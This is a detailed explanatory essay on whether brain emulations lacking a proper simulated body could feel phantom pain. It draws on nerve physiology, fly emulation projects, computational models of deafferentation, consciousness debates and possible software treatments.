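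So a resting hand still sends signals to the spinal cord, even though most of its fibres are quiet. If only 1,000 fibres fired ten times a second, the cord would receive 10,000 impulses every second. A builder who set every fibre to zero would be right about most of them but would remove the information about where the hand is.

Giving every fibre the same average firing rate would be worse. Pain fibres firing ten times a second would probably cause severe pain, since even a few impulses a second from them can hurt in healthy people. To reproduce the resting pattern, the emulation would have to keep some fibres silent and others active.

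Once the hand moves, the incoming signals depend on the outgoing commands. When the muscles that bend the fingers contract, their spindles would go slack and stop firing if the nervous system did not send them separate commands to tighten at the same time. A body model that received only the commands to the muscles would return the wrong spindle signals, even if the simulated fingers moved perfectly. The cells that send both kinds of command are in the spinal cord, so an emulation that ended at the top of the cord would also need a model of them.

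The signals would also need the right delays. A touch impulse travelling at 50 metres per second takes about 20 milliseconds to cover a metre, while an impulse in a slow pain fibre, at one metre per second, takes a second, so someone who stubs a toe feels the knock before the ache. A boundary at the sense organs would reproduce these delays automatically, but builders would have to add them at any other boundary.

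### What the 2008 roadmap proposes

Sandberg and Bostrom propose that the simulated body produce signals like these and that a separate program simulate its surroundings. The body could also be a physical robot, or a biological body with electronic connections to its nerves.

They divide environments into adequate and convincing, as they do bodies. An adequate environment gives the emulation enough input to become active and lets it act enough for its builders to evaluate it. They think computer games and virtual worlds may already be adequate, even though these offer only sights and sounds. A convincing environment would be hard or impossible to tell from reality. It wouldn't have to be accurate in every detail, because people are poor at noticing some errors. According to one study they cite, people can miss a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and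 a 3% change when they are.

For touch, the program would detect when the simulated body meets an object, calculate the forces on the skin, and add the vibrations produced when a finger slides over a surface or a tool probes it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that realistic touch may require updates about a thousand times a second. Position sense would come from simulated sensors in the body model's muscles and tendons, which would turn stretch and tension into nerve impulses. Balance would need only a small model of the fluid in the inner ear and the pull of gravity.

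They plan to simulate pain by activating pain receptors when a force or temperature is excessive, and add that pain from simulated inflammation "may be unnecessary verisimilitude". This treats pain as something the body model sends to the brain, so a builder could prevent it by not sending it. That would prevent the pain of a stubbed toe, but not pain that arises in the copied nervous system when ordinary signals are missing, which is the main concern raised by avulsions and spinal cord injuries.

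Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second. Computers passed that speed long ago, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that one supercomputer, El Capitan, performs more than 1.5 billion billion, thousands of times as many. But the estimate covers simulating the world and its effects on the senses, not finding out which of the 17,000 touch fibres in a particular person's palm should fire, and when. Faster computers don't solve that problem, because it is one of measurement.

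The roadmap suggests getting such measurements by recording normal activity in the nerves and spinal cord with large arrays of electrodes. Builders could use the recordings to check a body model, or play the same recording to several versions of an emulation and compare the results. A recording of a resting hand might be a good source of background activity. Recordings would be less useful for simulating a moving hand, because they wouldn't respond to what the emulation was trying to do.

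Sandberg and Bostrom say that in the short term an emulation doesn't strictly need a body or environment, except to keep the brain functioning, but that both become important over longer periods. As evidence, they cite research from 1966 in which sensory or motor deprivation impaired volunteers' thinking and perception within a few days. The volunteers' nerves were still working, so an emulation with no input at all might be affected sooner or more severely.

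The roadmap suggests that convincing surroundings might be needed only if the long-term mental well-being of an emulated person were at stake. It says a person might adapt to merely adequate surroundings but would probably find them confining or short of stimulation. A much smaller fault could affect only the signals from a hand, and the roadmap doesn't discuss whether a badly simulated limb might hurt.

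### Does it have to be the person's own body?

Zanichelli and colleagues set out two positions on how closely a simulated body must match the original. The first is that a faithful emulation may need a close copy. The brain and spinal cord have adjusted a person's skills to the length and weight of their limbs and the strength of their muscles, so those skills might not work in another body. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also shape mood, drives and temperament, and perhaps parts of the person's sense of identity.

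According to the second position, the brain is what matters. Memories and personality outlast changes in mood and hormone levels. People can lose limbs and organs, or have a cochlea replaced by an implant, and remain themselves. Builders could connect artificial inputs and outputs to the brain's ordered maps of the body. The body would then only need to be adequate, provided the emulation could adapt to it.

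The evidence from injuries supports the second position on identity, since even people with losses as large as IW's remain themselves. The stable hand maps in scans before and after amputation also suggest that the places to connect would still be there. But a body good enough to preserve identity can still be very unpleasant to live with. IW needed years to learn to move again, and many amputees are in pain.

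The argument about adaptation is also weaker than it looks. The stable maps help if a builder connects each input to the right place, but they also suggest that an adult brain may not rearrange itself much to correct wrong connections. When a cut nerve in the hand is repaired, many of the regrown fibres reach the wrong patch of skin, and for years afterwards adults often misjudge where something has touched them.

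Zanichelli and colleagues don't choose between the positions. They expect better body simulations to let researchers settle the question by experiment.

### What researchers have built for flies

Researchers have tested these choices further in the fruit fly than in any other animal with legs. The fly's nerve cord does much the same job as a human spinal cord and connects to the brain through a narrow neck. Researchers who simulate only the brain therefore cut it off at the equivalent of the top of the spinal cord.

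A demonstration by the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention in March 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. It had released the code for the brain, which came from research published in 2024, but not the new code connecting it to the body.

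Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the result more modestly. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a connectome (a map of neurons and their connections). The virtual body has 87 joints and moves according to simulated physics. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. In the demonstration, the fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats.

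The emulated brain receives a small selection of the signals a real fly's brain receives. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and the virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The team also feeds in activity from a model of the fly's visual system, but calls this "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. In its account, the team doesn't mention any signals to the brain about leg position.

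The outgoing signals are even sparser. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. The model uses a handful, including two for steering, one for walking forward and a few for grooming. It has no nerve cord, so separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. The team compares this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

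Eon Systems acknowledges that nobody knows how strongly a given stimulus should activate a sensory neuron, or how much a descending neuron should change the fly's speed. It chose its own values by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. It also says that exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds, or about 67 times a second, may be too slow for some behaviours. The roadmap suggests about a thousand exchanges a second for realistic touch. Hunger, hormones and learning are also largely missing.

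The fly's behaviour looked right despite all this, but that is weak evidence that its signals were right. Brunton and colleagues (2026) made this point in *The digital sphinx* by attaching a model of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly. They connected the fly's 148 position and movement sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responded to touch or to chemicals. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints.

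The resulting model walked like a fly, with highly realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although the worm's nervous system had never controlled a leg. The researchers had changed none of the worm's connections, and all the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues argue that almost any sufficiently rich network could have replaced the worm's nervous system, and that the model provides no information about either animal.

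Eon's fly is less arbitrary than that. Experiments on real flies had linked its taste neurons to feeding and its steering neurons to turning, so the signals it uses have some biological meaning. But its walking also comes from a trained program outside the brain model. The experiment is a stronger warning for a human emulation, because its builders would care what the signals felt like, as well as whether the body walked. Normal movement would not prove that the emulation was receiving normal signals from its legs.

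### Adding the nerve cord

Researchers can now move the boundary further out. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a single map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. HHMI Janelia had announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) as a seamless map from one animal. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. Eon's brain model has 140,000, which suggests that the cord has roughly 15% of a fly's central neurons, a far larger share than in humans.

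A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026, indicates what an emulation would lose if it were cut off at the neck. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, behaviours are often controlled by local circuits near the relevant body part rather than by a single command centre in the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* compares these circuits to reflexes and quotes a neuroscientist who thinks they would make actions a little faster. In *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, Cheong, Eichler and colleagues (2026) found that the pathways from descending neurons to motor neurons in the male nerve cord are organised in modules.

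These maps show connections but not activity, so they can't prove how a circuit works. They make it less plausible that a few descending neurons could replace everything below the neck. They also support the roadmap's advice to include the spinal cord, though functions may be divided differently between the brain and spinal cord in humans.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the nerve cord as a potential "game changer" for simulations because it gives a model brain the wiring it needs to move a virtual body. After the male fly connectome came out, people used it in videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had learned to play a single music track and made little use of what it saw. Other demonstrations added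 software so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered, as with the worm that walked like a fly.

### Matching each signal to the right fibre

Even a complete map of the brain and cord doesn't show what every incoming fibre is for. Brunton and colleagues say much more work is needed to identify the thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly maps and connect them to the right sensors and muscles. Mineault notes that the map also leaves out the exact strength of each connection and how quickly it acts.

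In a human emulation, the difficulty of tracing each fibre to its origin in the body would depend on where the scan stopped. If builders scanned the nerves all the way to the skin, they could see where each fibre ended. If they stopped at the dorsal roots, they would have hundreds of thousands of cut fibres and no direct record of where each came from. They could infer a good deal from each fibre's thickness, its chemical markers, and where it ends in the spinal cord or brainstem, since the body map there is orderly. For a fibre from a finger, this would probably identify the finger, but perhaps not the exact spot on it.

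Assigning a nerve fibre to slightly the wrong place on the body might not matter much. Touching the thumb would produce a feeling slightly to one side, as it does in people with repaired nerves. Mistaking the fibre's type could be much worse. If builders mistook a pain fibre for a touch fibre, every light touch on that part of the simulated skin would send a pain signal. If they mistook it for a muscle spindle fibre, it would send pain signals even while the hand lay still.

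If the emulation could speak, builders could look for such errors by activating one fibre at a time and asking what it felt and where, as researchers do when they stimulate the nerves of amputees to produce touch in a phantom foot. With so many fibres, they could test only a sample and would have to infer the rest. They would also have to start the emulation before they could ask, so it would already be receiving any signals they had got wrong.

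## Would an emulation with a missing or crude body suffer?

An emulation with a missing or crude body might suffer, but the evidence from patients doesn't show that it would. The argument that it would be in pain has four premises: the emulation can have experiences; the source of the pain lies inside the part of the nervous system that the builders copied; the model reproduces the activity that makes patients hurt, including the slow changes that follow a loss of input; and any synthetic signals the builders supply don't prevent the pain.

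If experience depends on how a brain is organised, a more detailed emulation is more likely to feel something, and also more likely to include whatever causes phantom limb pain in patients. An accurate emulation could therefore be more likely to suffer than a rough one.

### Can an emulation feel anything?

A common view in philosophy is that experience depends on a system's organisation, not its material. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, explains a version from Hilary Putnam, in which a brain and a computer would have the same kind of mind if each state of one matched a state of the other and played the same role.

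Shores also retells a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a machine replaces a patient's brain with a computer emulation, one thin layer at a time, while she is awake. After each layer, she confirms that she feels no change. Her answers prove little, because an accurate emulation would produce the same answers whether or not she still felt anything.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a similar replacement to argue that organisation is enough for experience. He imagines surgeons replacing the neurons of someone in severe pain, one by one, with chips that do exactly the same job. If chips can't support experience, the pain must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually. He finds it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end the pain. If the pain faded, someone halfway through would feel a faint ache while sincerely insisting that it was agony. Chalmers thinks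 a rational person who is paying attention could hardly be so wrong about what they feel, so he concludes that the pain would stay the same.

This argument rests on what seems plausible, and it assumes that a chip can do everything that matters in a neuron. It also implies that if each person in China acted as one neuron and signaled to the others by radio, the population as a whole could feel pain. Chalmers discusses this case and accepts the conclusion, though many people find it absurd.

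In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trends, but more plausible as systems become more like brains or more like living things. A brain emulation would be about as brain-like as software can be, but it would not be alive, so his view doesn't give a clear answer about whether it would be conscious.

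People who doubt that computers can be conscious often point out that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Neither example shows whether pain is more like wetness or more like addition. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* adds that it isn't always clear which property computers lack, or why it matters.

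The cognitive scientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson argue that a mind needs a living body. They imagine keeping a brain alive in a vat, which would have to feed the brain, remove its waste, and supply signals and chemicals that respond from moment to moment to what the brain does. They argue that such a vat would itself be a kind of body.

If feeling depends on the constant regulation of a body, a good enough simulation of one might meet that requirement. An emulation with no body might then feel nothing, and so not suffer from lacking one. If feeling requires a living body, no emulation could suffer. Studies of patients can't test either claim, because even a person with a complete spinal cord injury has a living body that sustains the brain.

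The same dispute has begun over flies. In September 2026, after a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual flies in online videos, Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The simplest of these models gives every neuron the same properties and sets the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which researchers chose by trial and error. These simplifications are good reasons to doubt that current fly models feel anything, but a faithful human emulation would not have them. Eon Systems, which made one of the virtual flies, believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, according to Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading*.

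No evidence from patients can decide between these views. The rest of the argument matters only if an emulation can feel something.

### Is the source of the pain in the part that builders copy?

Numbing the cut nerves relieved phantom limb pain in most of the amputees tested, but researchers still disagree about whether the nerves or the brain and spinal cord cause it. An emulation of the brain alone would leave out the nerves. *A neural network model of phantom limbs* (Spitzer, Böhler and colleagues, 1995) cites a comparison in two people who had both a chest-level spinal cord injury and an amputated arm. Each had a vivid phantom arm but only a weak, hard-to-describe phantom of the lower body, which suggests that leaving out the nerves could make a difference.

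The spinal injury had cut off far more of the body than the amputation had, so if losing input were enough to produce a vivid phantom, the lower body should have felt at least as real as the arm. The difference may be that the arm's damaged nerves could still send signals to the brain. An emulated brain without a body would receive no such signals, so its situation would be closer to that of the patients' lower bodies. But the comparison covered only two patients and looked at how vivid their phantoms were, not how much they hurt.

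Spitzer and colleagues say that people with spinal cord injuries rarely have phantoms, and only slight ones. Melzack disagrees, reporting that people with a complete break in the cord often feel a phantom body below it. He also describes five patients who had severe pain after a cordectomy, which suggests that the source of the pain is sometimes above the break, in the upper cord or the brain, and a copy of the brain and cord would include both.

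Ortiz-Catalan (2018), in *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses*, proposes that phantom limb pain arises in the brain when pain circuits become linked by chance to the idle circuits of the missing limb. If he is right, an emulation without a body could be at greater risk than an amputee, because the circuits for every body part would be idle. Two emulations of the same person, run with different random noise, could also form different links, so that only one was in pain.

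### What computer models do when they lose their input

Several research groups have built computer models of part of the nervous system and then removed the input. These models are far simpler than an emulation, but they show what must be true of a network for a loss of input to cause problems.

Spitzer and colleagues trained a 10-by-10 grid of artificial neurons to respond to letters. Similar letters came to activate neighbouring neurons, much as neighbouring body parts do in the brain's map of the body. To imitate an amputation, the researchers removed the letters that one quarter of the grid had learned and continued training with the remaining letters.

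With clean input, the neurons in that quarter mostly stayed inactive. When the researchers added noise to the input, in the form of random numbers, other letters began to activate these neurons, and more noise had a larger effect. Most of these letters had previously activated neurons near the empty quarter. Spitzer and colleagues think that damaged ganglion cells supply this noise in amputees and that a spinal cord injury blocks it.

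In this model, no input from the missing limb is safer than noisy input. But the model attributes phantoms to a takeover of the missing limb's area of the brain, and scans from before and after amputation showed no large takeover. The model also doesn't include pain signals, so it can't show when a phantom would hurt.

Boström, de Lussanet and colleagues (2014), in *A computational model unifies apparently contradictory findings concerning phantom pain*, did include pain signals. In their model of a hand, signals from touch and pain receptors pass through three gates, in the skin, in the spinal cord and just before the cortex. Each gate follows this rule:

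output = g × (x − h)

Here x is the strength of the signal, h is the gate's threshold and g is its gain, fixed at 1.234. Nothing passes if x is below h, and the output can't exceed 1. The researchers simulated amputation of the middle finger by stopping its signals. They also lowered the thresholds of the finger's spinal and cortical gates from 0.1 to 0.025, because they assumed that the nervous system compensates for lost input.

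The pain channels also produce occasional bursts without any stimulus, and these bursts enter the model just before the cortical gate. Before the amputation, a burst of normal resting strength, 0.05, can't pass the threshold of 0.1. After it, the same burst produces an output of 1.234 × (0.05 − 0.025), or about 0.03. Losing the finger's signals is therefore enough to let some pain activity through, which the researchers treat as weak phantom pain.

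To produce strong pain, they had to make the bursts five times as strong and five times as frequent. They also raised the cortical threshold to 0.15 because more activity was now reaching that gate. A burst of 0.25 then produces 1.234 × (0.25 − 0.15), or about 0.12, four times as much as before. With these settings, the model reproduced both the map shift that Flor's team had linked to pain and the strong phantom-hand activity that Makin's team had found.

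Boström and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why the bursts would become stronger. Because they can't ask the model whether it is in pain, they estimate its pain from the activity that passes the last gate. *Mathematical and Computational Models for Pain*, a review, objects that the model puts the source in the severed nerves, while current theories give more weight to changes in the brain and spinal cord. However, the bursts that turn weak pain into strong pain enter after the spinal gate. They could arise in the brain, and if they do, an emulation might reproduce them.

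*The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited* models a single pain gate. The researchers gave it normal signals for 50 steps, no signals for the next 50, and then faint signals like those a neuroma might send. The circuit settled into one of two states, and in both it signalled pain when it received no input. The model is only a small circuit with adjustable settings, but it shows that a pain gate can signal pain even when its input contains no pain signals.

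### Hallucinations in a network that can't see

People who lose their sight sometimes have vivid hallucinations of people, animals or objects, which they know aren't real. This is called Charles Bonnet syndrome, and researchers have compared it to phantom limbs. About 15% of people with impaired vision have these complex hallucinations, and about half have simple ones such as flashes and dots.

To study how this happens, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, trained layered networks on 60,000 images of either handwritten digits or simple shapes, until the networks could generate similar images themselves. They then replaced the input with a blank image and let each artificial neuron adjust its own excitability:

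change in excitability = rate × (usual activity − current activity)

A neuron that was less active than usual became easier to activate. The networks produced nothing at first, then quite suddenly began to produce recognisable digits and shapes, although their connections hadn't changed. The delay fits reports from people who lost their sight abruptly and began to hallucinate hours or days later.

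The networks hallucinated sooner when shown random white dots than when shown a blank image. When the researchers blanked only the top half of the images, the hallucinations stayed in that half, and most were of shapes small enough to fit there. When they showed a network the same image over and over, it began to hallucinate other objects, even though its overall activity had started at or above the normal level. The neurons for the missing objects were underactive and became more excitable.

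This suggests that a crude simulated hand might not prevent phantom sensations if it sent the right total amount of activity but always in the same pattern. But these networks model vision, and they produced the kinds of images they had learned. A deprived touch system might likewise produce mostly ordinary touch sensations rather than pain.

The same adjustment can also be useful. When the researchers blacked out 65% of each image, the networks recognised very little at first, but after adjusting they did almost as well as before. Slightly strengthening the incoming signals, as the brain chemical acetylcholine may do, also made a hallucinating network respond to the real image again. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still mostly leave out such chemicals, which adjust the activity of whole networks. An emulation without them might not produce a patient's pain, or might not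 suppress pain that a real brain would.

### A worked example of gain

Living brains make similar adjustments. According to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a review of Charles Bonnet syndrome, visual cortex doesn't fall silent when it loses its input. Its cells fire more without a stimulus, and the strength of their connections changes. A simple equation shows why this could be a problem:

output = gain × (signal + noise)

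Suppose the signal from a healthy hand is 9, the background noise is 1 and the gain is 1. The table shows what happens when the signal changes:

| Situation | Signal | Noise | Gain | Output | Share of output that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy hand | 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| No signal, gain frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| No signal, gain adjusts | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Crude hand, gain adjusts | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
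| Full signal returns before the gain falls | 9 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

Without the signal, the brain can restore its usual output only by raising the gain to 10. The output then consists entirely of noise, which the person might feel as a phantom. If the builders froze the gain, the output would fall to 1, and any phantom might be faint.

Freezing the gain would also prevent useful adjustments, such as those that helped Reichert's networks recognise damaged images, and it would not relieve pain already present in the copied brain. The last row shows that if the builders ran an emulation without a body and connected one later, ordinary touch could at first feel ten times too strong.

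The example requires some noise, because amplifying zero still gives zero. Software needn't contain random noise, but activity from other parts of the emulated brain could have the same effect. Spitzer and colleagues argue that brains probably evolved to make use of noise, so a model without it might be less faithful.

### Would synthetic signals prevent the pain?

Some artificial signals relieve distress in people. Stimulating the nerve that once served a missing foot reduced phantom pain in two men, and larger breaths from a ventilator relieve air hunger. But these signals reached living nervous systems that could already interpret them, and an emulation's builders might send signals that the emulated brain can't interpret.

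*Pain and Reorganization after Amputation* suggests that phantom pain is linked to prediction errors. When an amputee tries to move the missing hand, the hand's area in the brain becomes active, but that activity doesn't match the signals the brain expects to receive. If this is right, a crude simulated hand that often failed to match the emulation's commands could cause more pain than no hand. But a mismatch alone can't be enough to cause pain, a limitation that also applies to the similar theory behind mirror therapy.

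Brains can also learn to use signals that seem meaningless at first. Spitzer and colleagues give the example of cochlear implants, which send the hearing nerve a pattern unlike the one from a working ear. Speech initially sounds like babble, but after several months some people can understand it well enough to talk on the telephone, where they can't lip-read. This suggests that synthetic signals don't have to resemble natural ones if they reliably carry information. However, learning to use them took months, and the example concerns understanding speech, not avoiding pain.

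### Four kinds of emulation

An emulation with no body would probably feel a phantom one, since even people with healthy limbs feel phantoms within half an hour of a nerve block. It is much less certain that the phantom body would hurt. Losing all bodily input may even disturb the brain less than losing part of it. Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet syndrome may tend to stop once a person is completely blind, and Reichert and colleagues suggest that neurons may need some remaining input to produce them. Air hunger is a more definite risk than pain, because raised carbon dioxide caused it in all the paralysed volunteers.

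If an emulation's body provided only some of the normal signals, the emulation might have a phantom only where signals were missing, like the networks that hallucinated in the blank half of an image. This could still be worse than having no body. For example, if the body model left out the signals from one balance organ, the emulation might feel violent spinning, which it probably wouldn't feel if both were missing. The builders might also take longer to notice the problem, because the emulation could walk and talk.

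An emulation might adapt to a body of an unfamiliar shape more easily than people would expect. Spitzer and colleagues describe an operation in which surgeons separate the two bones in the stump of a forearm to make a gripping claw. In some patients, the phantom hand merges with the claw. Some phantom fingers disappear, others become the two prongs, and when the claw closes, the person feels the phantom hand grasp. These patients use their own living bone, muscle and skin, so an emulation might not adapt as well to a robot with wheels. It would probably still feel its legs, as amputees do, and these phantom legs might or might not hurt.

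If a person was in pain when their brain was scanned, the emulation could be in pain from the start, rather than developing it after the loss of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the usual way to map a brain's connections is to fix the brain with chemicals after death and slice it. This preserves structure but not ongoing electrical activity. The pain of a broken leg should therefore stop if the emulation receives no signals from the leg. But long-lasting changes, such as a sensitised spinal cord or a stored pain memory, could survive the scan.

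Whether the emulation felt pain would depend on details that are hard to measure. Electron microscopes show little about the receptors and ion channels that help determine how excitable a neuron is, so builders who guessed wrong might accidentally remove the pain or recreate it. Losing bodily input could also relieve some people's pain. If numbing a limb can stop pain after a stroke, as it did in one small study, an emulation of such a patient might be comfortable until it had a body.

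### Reasons to expect little suffering

Many people who lose bodily input through an amputation, a spinal cord injury or a stroke never develop pain. Losing input therefore doesn't make pain inevitable, even in a living nervous system, where damaged nerves and inflammation add to the risk.

The spinal blocks that stopped phantom pain in Vaso's patients cut off both the ordinary signals from what remained of the leg and the abnormal signals from its cut nerves. An emulation without a body might receive neither kind of signal, so the blocks partly test what its experience would be like. Losing more input made the patients more comfortable, at least for a few hours. The effect might not last, because a brain may need days to become more sensitive in response to the loss.

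The computer models also give some grounds for optimism. In Boström's model, losing input caused only weak pain activity, and the researchers had to add the strong bursts themselves. In Spitzer's, the deprived area stayed mostly quiet without noise. If these bursts and this noise come mainly from damaged nerves, an emulation of the brain alone would lack them. Reichert's networks became active without outside input, but their activity resembled what they had learned. Most people have felt far more harmless touch than pain, so a phantom body might mostly feel ordinary.

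People also adapt to severe losses, as IW did when he learned to walk again. An emulation could do the same if it modeled learning and adjustment well enough. IW's adaptation took years of effort, and some patients' pain never fades. Still, the possibility of adaptation makes it less likely that an emulation's first hours without a body would be typical of what followed.

Finally, the emulation might not be conscious. An emulation of the cortex alone could settle into sleep-like slow waves, as isolated cortex does after a hemispherotomy, and feel nothing even if its pain circuits were very active. This is less likely if the emulation includes the thalamus and brainstem.

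## Could the treatments be adapted for an emulation?

Most treatments for phantom limb pain have an equivalent in software, and the safest ones change only the simulated body or the signals it sends. Treatments that edit the emulated nervous system are riskier, because they could also affect memory, personality or the ability to report pain. Unlike doctors, builders could pause an emulation, restore an earlier state or test a treatment on a copy, though the copy might suffer as much as the original. Nobody has tried any of this, so these claims are inferences.

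### What each treatment would become

| Treatment, and what it changes in a patient | Equivalent in software | Does it edit the copied nervous system? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror therapy or virtual reality: what the patient sees | A visible simulated hand that follows the emulation's commands | No | Late or wrong movements could hurt |
| Reinnervation surgery: where the cut fibres end | Connecting the modelled fibres to simulated muscle or skin | Only if the builders copied the cut nerve | Fibres could connect to the wrong kind of sensor |
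| Prosthesis with feeling: the signals in the nerve | Touch and position signals that match movement | No | Signals could be too strong or reach the wrong fibres |
| Nerve block: whether signals get through | Setting the hand's signals to zero | No | The hand could become a phantom |
| Surgery on the spinal cord: which cells survive | Silencing or weakening particular model cells | Yes | The edit could remove more than the pain |

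A mirror can only show the healthy hand's movements in reverse, but a simulated hand could follow the commands meant for the missing hand and send back touch and position signals. It would have to move promptly and in the right direction. One of Ramachandran's patients felt pain when shown an impossible movement, and an emulation might react similarly if its hand opened when it had tried to make a fist.

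Reinnervation would matter only if the builders had copied a cut nerve. They could then connect each fibre to a simulated sensor of the right type, without waiting for regrowth. This could work better than the operation, in which fibres from the skin can grow only into muscle. If the emulation began at the dorsal roots, it would have no cut nerve, and the builders would supply the missing signals.

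The builders should restore those signals slowly if the brain had become more sensitive without them. In the earlier example, where the gain had risen to 10, restoring the full signal of 9 at once would produce ten times the usual output. Starting with a signal of 1 would produce 10 × (1 + 1) = 20, which is twice the usual output. The builders could then strengthen the signal as the gain fell.

A simulated nerve block could be more selective than lidocaine, which can stop touch signals along with pain signals. Builders could block only the pain fibres from one hand. They shouldn't block all signals from the body, because that would remove the lung signals that relieve air hunger. Blocking signals from the hand would have no effect if the emulation wasn't receiving any.

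A treatment that changes only the signals an emulated brain receives can still have lasting effects, because the brain learns from those signals. Switching them off wouldn't necessarily return the emulation to its earlier state. Patients' brains also change in this way, and the change is usually part of the treatment's aim.

### Editing the cells that cause the pain

Surgeons relieve some avulsion pain by destroying cells in the dorsal horn. A builder could set the output of the emulated versions of these cells to zero, or make them slightly harder to activate, and could reverse the change exactly. The milder adjustment might avoid the numbness that surgery can cause. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) suggests using this kind of control for research, by switching single neurons, parts of neurons or whole populations on and off.

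It would be hard to know which cells to change. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, as long as they knew its parts and how each part responds. The builders could then have an emulation that was in pain and not know which of its cells caused the pain.

The builders could record every cell and look for those that are more active when the emulation says it is in pain. But these would also include cells that direct attention to the pain, store a memory of it or put it into words. Silencing the last kind might only stop the emulation from reporting pain it still felt, which would look like a cure to the builders.

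Another possible target is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the front of the brain. NeuroBriefs (2026), a neuroscience blog, explains that the touch cortex helps register a pain's location and strength, while the anterior cingulate has more to do with how awful it feels, although the division isn't perfect. Surgeons have destroyed small parts of this region in people with pain that nothing else relieved. Some of these patients say they still feel the pain but it bothers them less. Some also take less initiative afterward, which shows how an edit meant to relieve pain could also change someone's personality.

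Tests before and after an edit could catch some of the damage. *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing what an emulation can do to decide how much biological detail it needs. Similar tests could show whether an edited emulation still had its memories and skills, but they would be less useful for detecting pain it could no longer report. Builders could look for such pain by letting the emulation choose between the old and new settings without mentioning pain, though an edit might affect its choices too.

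### Sandberg's principle

Builders need to worry about any of this only if the emulation can suffer, which they may be unable to find out. Given this uncertainty, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes that we assume an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). By this principle, if it would be wrong to pinch a laboratory rat's tail, it would also be wrong to pinch an emulated rat's.

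Evidence could override this assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the example of an emulation whose electrical activity looks nothing like the real animal's. He says activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that the emulation isn't conscious, but he finds that case more worrying because the model would be closer to a real brain.

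Sandberg also thinks pain relief could be much better in software than in animals, because builders could "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests either giving emulated animals such virtual painkillers or building them without pain systems. Like the roadmap's plan for pain, virtual painkillers might not relieve phantom pain that arises inside the copied brain. Leaving out the pain systems could prevent that pain too, but only if the builders knew which circuits to omit, and a human emulation without those circuits might no longer be a faithful copy of the person.

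The Ars Technica article points out that this plan assumes pain is the only source of suffering. Sandberg doesn't seem to believe that. According to Gizmodo, he said in a talk that an emulation's surroundings might be too boring and need improving.

Others object to the principle itself. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, an online discussion of a draft of the paper, one reader found it hard to take a paper on suffering software seriously when it never defines suffering. Another replied by quoting the draft's statement that we don't yet have a good understanding of what suffering is. This defence is reasonable, since the principle is meant for people who lack that understanding. But the missing definition would still be a problem for treatment, because builders would need some way to tell whether a virtual painkiller had worked.

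Michael Cook argues in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* that the principle leads to enforceable rights for software. He finds this absurd, and so doubts the thinking behind animal rights. His argument persuades only people who already find the conclusion absurd. It also has less force for a human emulation, because someone could reject animal rights and still think it wrong to ignore what appears to be a person asking for help.

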